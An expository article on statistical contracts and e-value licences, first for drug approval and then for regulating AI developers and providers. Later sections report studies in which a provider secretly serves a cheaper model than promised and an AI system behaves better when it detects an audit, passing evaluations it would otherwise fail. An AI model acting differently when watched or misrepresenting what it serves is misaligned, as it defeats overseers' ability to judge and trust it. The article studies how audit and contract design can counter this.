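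One safe alternative is to pay fixed amounts when the evidence reaches set milestones. By Ville's inequality, the probability that a useless drug's evidence ever reaches a level *a* is at most 1/*a*. A payment of *r* at that milestone therefore costs the regulator at most *r*/*a* on average when the drug is useless. If the sum of *r*/*a* over all milestones is at most *C*, null agents cannot expect a profit. The table shows two schedules from Chugg and colleagues' simulations.

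| Evidence reached | Chance for a useless drug | Early schedule: payment | r/a | Late schedule: payment | r/a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | at most 1/2 | 1.6C | 0.8C | 0.2C | 0.1C |
| 4 | at most 1/4 | 0.4C | 0.1C | 0.4C | 0.1C |
| 8 | at most 1/8 | 0.8C | 0.1C | 6.4C | 0.8C |
| Total | | 2.8C | C | 7C | C |

Both schedules limit a null agent's expected earnings to C. An effective drug whose evidence keeps growing eventually passes all three milestones, so its maker earns 2.8C under the early schedule and 7C under the late one. The late schedule is better for effective agents that can wait.

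The proof covers deterrence, so the simulations measure how much an agent with an effective drug can earn using a simple strategy. Chugg and colleagues took a drug with a 70% success rate and compared several betting rules with the best possible strategy. When a reward lost only 0.5% of its value with each round of waiting, every fixed-stake rule earned at least 98% of the maximum.

With a discount of 10% per round, the choice of rule mattered much more. Under the late schedule, a company earned 63% of the maximum if it used the stake that makes the evidence grow fastest (0.8). It earned 87% with a rule that allows for impatience by betting more aggressively, and 69% with a rule that estimates an unknown success rate as the results come in. Very impatient companies may not apply at all, because with these success rates, a company that discounts each round by 29% or more cannot expect a profit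 from any milestone schedule based on these bets.

When rewards came only at the end, the rule that allows for impatience came within 2% of the best strategy in the main simulations. It did much worse when successes were rare. When the success rate was 2%, the required rate was 1% and the discount was 10% per round, the rule lost at least 29% of the achievable value, because a single success pushed the evidence far past the company's planned stopping point.

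Bates and colleagues' original framework already included a contract with several stages. The company pays for each stage separately and may use up part of its licence between stages. The regulator adds the cost of the new stage to what remains of the licence and multiplies the sum by an e-value from that stage's data. Suppose the first stage costs $10 million and gives an e-value of 3, so the licence is worth $30 million. The company earns $5 million of this, which leaves $25 million, and pays $20 million for a second stage. The regulator then multiplies $45 million by the second e-value. An e-value of 4 raises the licence to $180 million, and an e-value of 0.2 cuts it to $9 million.

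Paying by stage is closer to how companies fund clinical trials, but the contract must fix the maximum number of stages in advance. Chugg and colleagues explain that the proof of deterrence fails without a limit on total spending. A gambler with unlimited credit can beat a fair game by raising the stake after every loss, and a null agent might do something similar. Their own contract avoids this problem because the company pays only once, so the trial can continue indefinitely.

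### Developers who misstate what they know

As the previous section explained, likelihood-ratio licences reward a company for exaggerating its drug's effect, and they can make a placebo profitable if the company understates the noise in the data. If the company claims an effect of m and a variance of s² when the true variance is σ², a placebo's expected e-value is

exp(m²(σ² − s²) / (2s⁴)).

With a claimed effect of 1, a true variance of 1 and a claimed variance of 0.5, this equals e, so the company can expect to earn about 2.7C.

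Ramdas repairs this with licences that remain valid e-values whatever the true variance is. Suppose that the company knows its drug's average effect but not the variance. If it claims an effect of m and the trial result is x, its licence is

C × (1 + η[K(x − m) − K(x)]),

where K is a bell-shaped curve that peaks at 1 when its argument is zero, and η is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The licence exceeds C if the result is closer to the claim than to zero, and falls below C if it is closer to zero. Results cluster around the true effect, so an honest claim gives the highest average whatever the variance.

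For example, suppose η is 0.9, K has the width of a standard normal curve, and the true variance is 1. A company whose drug has an effect of 1 can expect 1.14C if it reports that effect and 0.74C if it claims an effect of 3. Under a likelihood-ratio licence, the same exaggeration would bring in an expected 20C. A company with a placebo can expect 0.86C if it claims an effect of 1, so it does not take part. For companies that know both the effect and the variance, Ramdas gives a second menu that makes reporting both truthfully the best choice.

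However, these licences never reach 2C, so a company with overwhelming evidence earns little more than one with a decent result. Ramdas therefore adds a second component that depends only on how many results are positive. Because it does not depend on the claim, the incentive to be honest remains intact. This component can be very large. For example, ten positive results out of ten give an e-value of 186.

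These menus assume normally distributed data, though the one for companies that do not know the variance also works for any symmetric distribution with a single peak. Some such restriction is unavoidable. If outcomes can be arbitrarily bad, a product might look good in nearly every trial and still have an average effect of zero, because of a disaster too rare to show up in the sample. Ramdas proves that a contract that is safe against all such products cannot make any effective product profitable. If there is a known limit on how bad an outcome can be, this problem disappears, and two independent observations are enough to elicit an honest report of the average.

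Ramdas also assumes that companies maximise their average payout, that the cost is known and does not depend on the claim, and that the company makes its claim before an experiment that the regulator can verify. The paper calls strategic manipulation of the data "arguably impossible to handle". It also leaves open what happens when a company chooses both its claim and its stopping time, so a menu that leads companies to make truthful claims may not do so in a sequential contract.

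### Subsidies and several developers

Chugg and colleagues discuss, as related work, a 2026 paper by Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez in which the regulator pays a fraction of the trial's cost to maximise social welfare. The company is unsure whether its product works and updates its belief as the data come in. A subsidy makes deterrence harder, because a null agent is kept out by the risk of losing its own money. If the regulator pays half of a $10 million trial and approval is worth $1 billion, the loosest level that still deters null agents falls from 1% to 0.5%.

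The bound on the Bayes false discovery rate still holds for a group of developers who face the same costs and rewards, since the group's rate is an average of the individual ones. Chugg, Jordan and Ramdas extend statistical contracts to several agents in another 2026 paper. Nguyen, Fallah and Jordan study a single developer that submits one project after another. In that setting, the regulator can also make future access to testing depend on how earlier projects turned out.

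## Applying the idea to regulators and AI developers

At a congressional hearing in 2023, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor, called for an "FDA-like regulatory regime" for AI. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) call such a regime approval regulation, in which a firm must test its product and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may release it. A statistical contract would suit this regime, since an AI developer knows more about its model than the regulator does and profits from approval.

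Carpenter and Ezell doubt that drug regulation would carry over easily to AI. A molecule stays the same after approval, and doctors largely know which harms to look for. Customers can change an AI model's risks by retraining it or building it into other software, and it may cause harms that nobody has imagined. Someone could also steal a copy of a model before the regulator decides whether to approve it. Carpenter and Ezell think better testing and a concentrated industry might reduce these obstacles, and they do not conclude that approval regulation cannot work.

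The EU AI Act already requires high-risk systems to be assessed before they go on the market, but this requirement is not a statistical contract. As deVadoss (2026) points out in *Conformance as a Distribution*, the Act does not specify how confident an assessor must be or how long the result remains valid.

### A fee and a choice of licences

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) adapts Bates and colleagues' contract to AI. The entry cost C is now a fee the provider pays the regulator, and the licence grants a market share worth at most R. The regulator tests the model from the outside, without seeing its code or training data.

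Even an empty menu keeps null agents out, so Singh and colleagues also require the menu to offer every provider with a compliant model a licence with an expected value above C. They ask which requirements a regulator can enforce with a menu that has both properties.

Cautious providers would probably avoid the all-or-nothing licence. A provider with logarithmic utility, for example, would never accept a licence that might pay nothing. It would choose one that pays C times a likelihood ratio, capped at R, comparing its own model with the most similar non-compliant one.

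### Which requirements a regulator can enforce

Singh and colleagues prove that a menu with both properties exists if and only if the non-compliant distributions of test results form a credal set. A credal set is closed and convex, so any mixture of its members also belongs to it.

To see why mixtures matter, suppose that models A and B both fail the requirement. Under an incentive-aligned licence, each has an expected payout of at most C. A provider could toss a coin for every query to decide which model answers it. The expected payout of this mixture is the average of the other two, so it is also at most C. If the regulator considers the mixture compliant, it cannot make entry profitable for the mixture without also making it profitable for A or B. The set of non-compliant models must also be closed, because if non-compliant models can come arbitrarily close to a compliant one, a continuous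 licence cannot pay more than C on average for the compliant one either.

Conversely, suppose that the non-compliant distributions do form a credal set and that Q is a distribution outside it. A standard result in geometry then provides a score h whose average is higher under Q than under any non-compliant distribution. Let m be the highest average that a non-compliant distribution can reach. The licence

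f = C + ε(h − m)

pays at most C on average for every non-compliant model and more than C for Q. The number ε only has to be small enough to keep f between 0 and R. The expected profit can be tiny, however, so a provider that barely complies might stay out because of any cost that the model omits.

A minimum average accuracy satisfies the condition, but a minimum for each group of users does not. Suppose a model must be more than 70% accurate for each of two groups. Model A scores 95% and 55%, and model B scores 55% and 95%. Both fail, but an equal mixture of them scores 75% for each group and passes. Singh and colleagues list worst-group performance among the enforceable requirements in their main text, but in their closing discussion they say that it violates the condition, as this example shows it does.

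A regulator could also forbid all mixtures of non-compliant models. In this example, that would raise the requirement to an average above 85% across the two groups. The higher requirement would keep out every non-compliant model, but also a model that scored 80% for both groups.

Singh and colleagues illustrate the danger of mixtures with a test that has three possible outcomes.

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
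|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden model 1 | 35% | 35% | 30% |
| Forbidden model 2 | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| Forbidden model 3 | 30% | 35% | 35% |
| Equal mixture | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

A naive regulator compares the provider's results with each forbidden model separately and bases the licence on the closest match. After one test, the mixture's likelihood ratio is at most 0.333/0.35, or 0.95, so the provider recovers at most 95% of its fee. But over many tests, the three outcomes occur equally often, which none of the forbidden models would produce. The evidence eventually grows by about 0.26% per test and typically reaches 50 after roughly 3,000 tests. A regulator that also forbids mixtures never pays this provider more than its fee.

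The theorem treats the whole test record as a single draw, which makes it stricter than many regulators would need. If the tests are independent and the model doesn't change, the regulator can calculate an e-value for each group and base the licence on the smaller one. If a model fails for either group, its average e-value for that group is at most 1, so the developer still cannot expect a profit. A model that scores 80% for both groups will eventually accumulate strong evidence for both. The regulator can therefore enforce the 70% minimum, provided it is willing to accept the mixture of A and B as compliant.

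### Tests on image classifiers and simulated data

Singh and colleagues tried the mechanism on Waterbirds, a set of images that place photographed birds on land or water backgrounds. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds appear on water, so a model can do well by using the background instead of the bird. The regulator wants to keep such models out. One provider trained its model in the ordinary way, which often produces this fault, and the other used a method that reduces errors on the worst-performing combination of bird and background.

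The fee was 15 and the market cap 250. The regulator used the first 300 images to calibrate its comparison. After that, the second provider's licence grew exponentially to the cap, while the first provider's never covered the fee. Almost all of the difference came from birds on unusual backgrounds.

The test was favourable because the regulator built its forbidden set from an ordinarily trained model and random guessing, so it already had an example of the fault it was looking for.

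The second experiment simulated a fairness rule that required the rates of positive decisions for two groups to differ by less than 60 percentage points, a very lax standard. The provider bet on the fairness of its own decisions, using an e-process like those in the previous section, and the regulator had no explicit list of unfair models. A provider with a gap of 40 points took part, and one with a gap of 60 points stayed out.

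The rule also deters some providers that comply. It compares pairs of individual decisions, which differ more often than the group averages do. With the simulation's figures, a provider with a gap of 52.5 to 60 points meets the standard but cannot expect a profit.

Frontier models are much harder to test. The image classifiers chose between two labels and had one known fault, and the fairness experiment involved no AI model. A frontier model writes free text and carries out long tasks, so a regulator would first have to decide what counts as a failure.

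### Contracts between customers and AI providers

*Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) applies related mathematics to a private contract, using data from deployed language models. The customer is the principal and the AI provider is the agent. The provider hides its actions rather than knowledge about a finished product. For example, it may promise an expensive model and secretly serve a cheaper one. The customer can leave at any time.

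Paying for each success does not always prevent this. On a set of 50 software tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 61% of the time at a cost of $27.03 per task, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 50% of the time at $8.05. If the customer leaves after the first success, the provider receives one payment whichever model it serves. That success costs the provider about $44 on average with Opus and $16 with Sonnet, so it prefers Sonnet.

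Velasevic and colleagues derive the contract with the smallest maximum payment that still prevents substitution. When the customer leaves, the contract pays a fixed sum if the results are at least as likely under the promised model as under the cheaper one, and nothing otherwise. The sum must be large enough to prevent substitution no matter when the customer leaves.

If a customer leaves after one task, serving Opus costs the provider an extra $18.98 and raises its chance of payment by 11 percentage points. To cover that extra cost, the payment must be at least $18.98/0.11, or about $173, even though the task costs $27.

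In another calculation, a contract for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was designed to stop the provider from substituting one older model, but it also made substituting any other Claude model on the leaderboard unprofitable. This does not hold in general, since such a contract can fail to deter a provider from substituting a model that is both worse and more expensive. The study used published success rates and costs, and no provider worked under the contract. Setting the payment requires knowing both models' success rates and costs, and the customer needs enough bargaining power to impose the terms.

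### Cheap evaluations and rare failures

In drug approval, the trial accounts for much of the entry cost, but an AI evaluation may cost very little compared with the revenue at stake. If the evaluation costs $1 million and approval would bring in $10 billion, the deterrence condition α ≤ C/R requires a type I error rate of at most 0.0001. To use a 1% error rate, the regulator would have to raise the entry cost to $100 million.

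Singh and colleagues warn that entry costs could strengthen large incumbents. The regulator could reduce this problem by making the fee proportional to the profit the licence permits. At the 1% level, a developer would pay $1 for every $100 of permitted profit, so a small developer could buy a licence with a low profit limit.

The alternative is a stricter test, which is more practical for AI than for drugs because running a model again usually costs much less than recruiting another patient. But the test questions have to be new. If a developer can practice on the same questions beforehand, it can wait to pay the fee until it knows that a bad model will pass, and the deterrence calculation no longer holds.

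Rare failures require many tests, however cheap each one is. Suppose that a model fails the requirement if it makes a dangerous error at least once in 1,000 uses, and that the developer believes the true rate is 1 in 10,000. Each test without an error multiplies the evidence by

0.9999/0.999 ≈ 1.0009.

Evidence of 1,000 therefore takes about 7,700 tests without an error. Each error divides the evidence by ten, which takes about 2,600 more tests to make up. If the developer is right about its model, it needs about 10,300 tests on average to reach 1,000. With an entry cost of $1 million, evidence of 1,000 allows $1 billion in profit. The full $10 billion would require evidence of 10,000, which takes about 10,200 tests without an error.

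If failures are ten times rarer, about ten times as many tests are needed. Reaching an evidence value of 1,000 that the failure rate is 1 in 10 million rather than 1 in a million takes about 7.7 million error-free tests, and each result has to be checked. That may be feasible when software can recognise an error, but not when an expert has to judge every answer.

### Harm to other people

The regulator relies on the deterrence condition to keep null agents out. That condition compares the developer's costs with its profits and leaves out harm to everyone else, so two models with the same entry cost and market face the same test even if one could do a thousand times more damage.

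Some developers may apply anyway because they misjudge their own product. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assume that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society about the harm their products could cause. Suppose such a developer submits a dangerous model to the test at the 0.0001 level. If approval would lead to $1 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $100 million, or 100 times the cost of the evaluation. A regulator concerned about such cases would need a stricter level than C/R, based on the possible harm.

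A limit on market share also does little to prevent harms that do not depend on sales. For example, a model with few paying customers could still help one of them carry out a serious attack.

### Tests that do not match real use

A licence based on test results is reliable only to the extent that the tests match real use. DeVadoss uses only synthetic data to examine two ways the tests can fail to do so.

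The first is a company that misdescribes how people will use its system. If the auditor draws test cases from the company's description, the company can overstate the share of easy cases. In deVadoss's simulations, a system was allowed to fail at most 5% of the time. When companies described the uses honestly, systems that exceeded this limit passed the audit 0.2% of the time. When companies could distort the description without penalty, such systems passed 46% of the time.

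The proposed remedy is a penalty that grows with the gap between the uses a company describes and the actual uses. A large enough penalty brought false approvals back to about 0.2%. No finite penalty makes companies completely honest, because the gain from a very small misstatement exceeds the penalty for it. The regulator also needs records of how people actually use the system.

The second problem is a system that behaves better when it recognises an audit. In one simulation, a system failed 6% of the time in real use but 60% less often when it detected an audit. If it detected every audit, it passed 74% of the time. DeVadoss proposes that the auditor secretly choose a random sample of real uses in advance and judge the outcomes afterwards. The system then has no separate audit to recognise, and the pass rate falls to 0.2%. This works only if the judges are independent and the system cannot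 tell which cases they will examine.

Random samples of real use also contain few cases from small groups. If a group accounts for 1% of uses, and the system fails 15% of the time for that group and 2% of the time for everyone else, an audit of 400 cases still passes the system 85% of the time. An auditor sampling at random would need about 31,200 cases to check that group properly.

### Beta tests and auctions

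An audit based on real use cannot happen before release, but it could happen during a limited release. Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator either allow immediate release or require a beta test with a limited number of users, and then decide after the test whether the developer may release the product widely or must withdraw it. Financial regulators already run similar schemes. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority introduced one in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted the approach.

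In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, this policy achieves the best outcome for society even though the regulator cannot observe what developers believe about the risks. A tax on harm falls short of that outcome because a developer's response to the tax depends on those beliefs. Mandatory testing therefore works better than a statistical contract when developers are overconfident, since it does not rely on them to opt out. However, the regulator has to judge the risks itself, and the public is exposed to some harm during the test. Testing also helps only if the developer can still withdraw the product afterwards.

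A provider that meets the requirement under Singh and colleagues' contract may have no reason to make its model any safer. To address this, Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024) propose an auction in *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*. The regulator rejects every model below a minimum standard, pairs the remaining models at random and rewards the safer one in each pair, for example with a tax credit. Developers then spend more on safety than the minimum requires. In simulations, the auction raised compliance by about 20% and participation by up to 15% compared with a minimum standard alone. But Bornstein and colleagues assume that greater spending always produces a safer model and that the regulator can measure the result accurately, so their auction does not deal with unsafe models that pass by luck.
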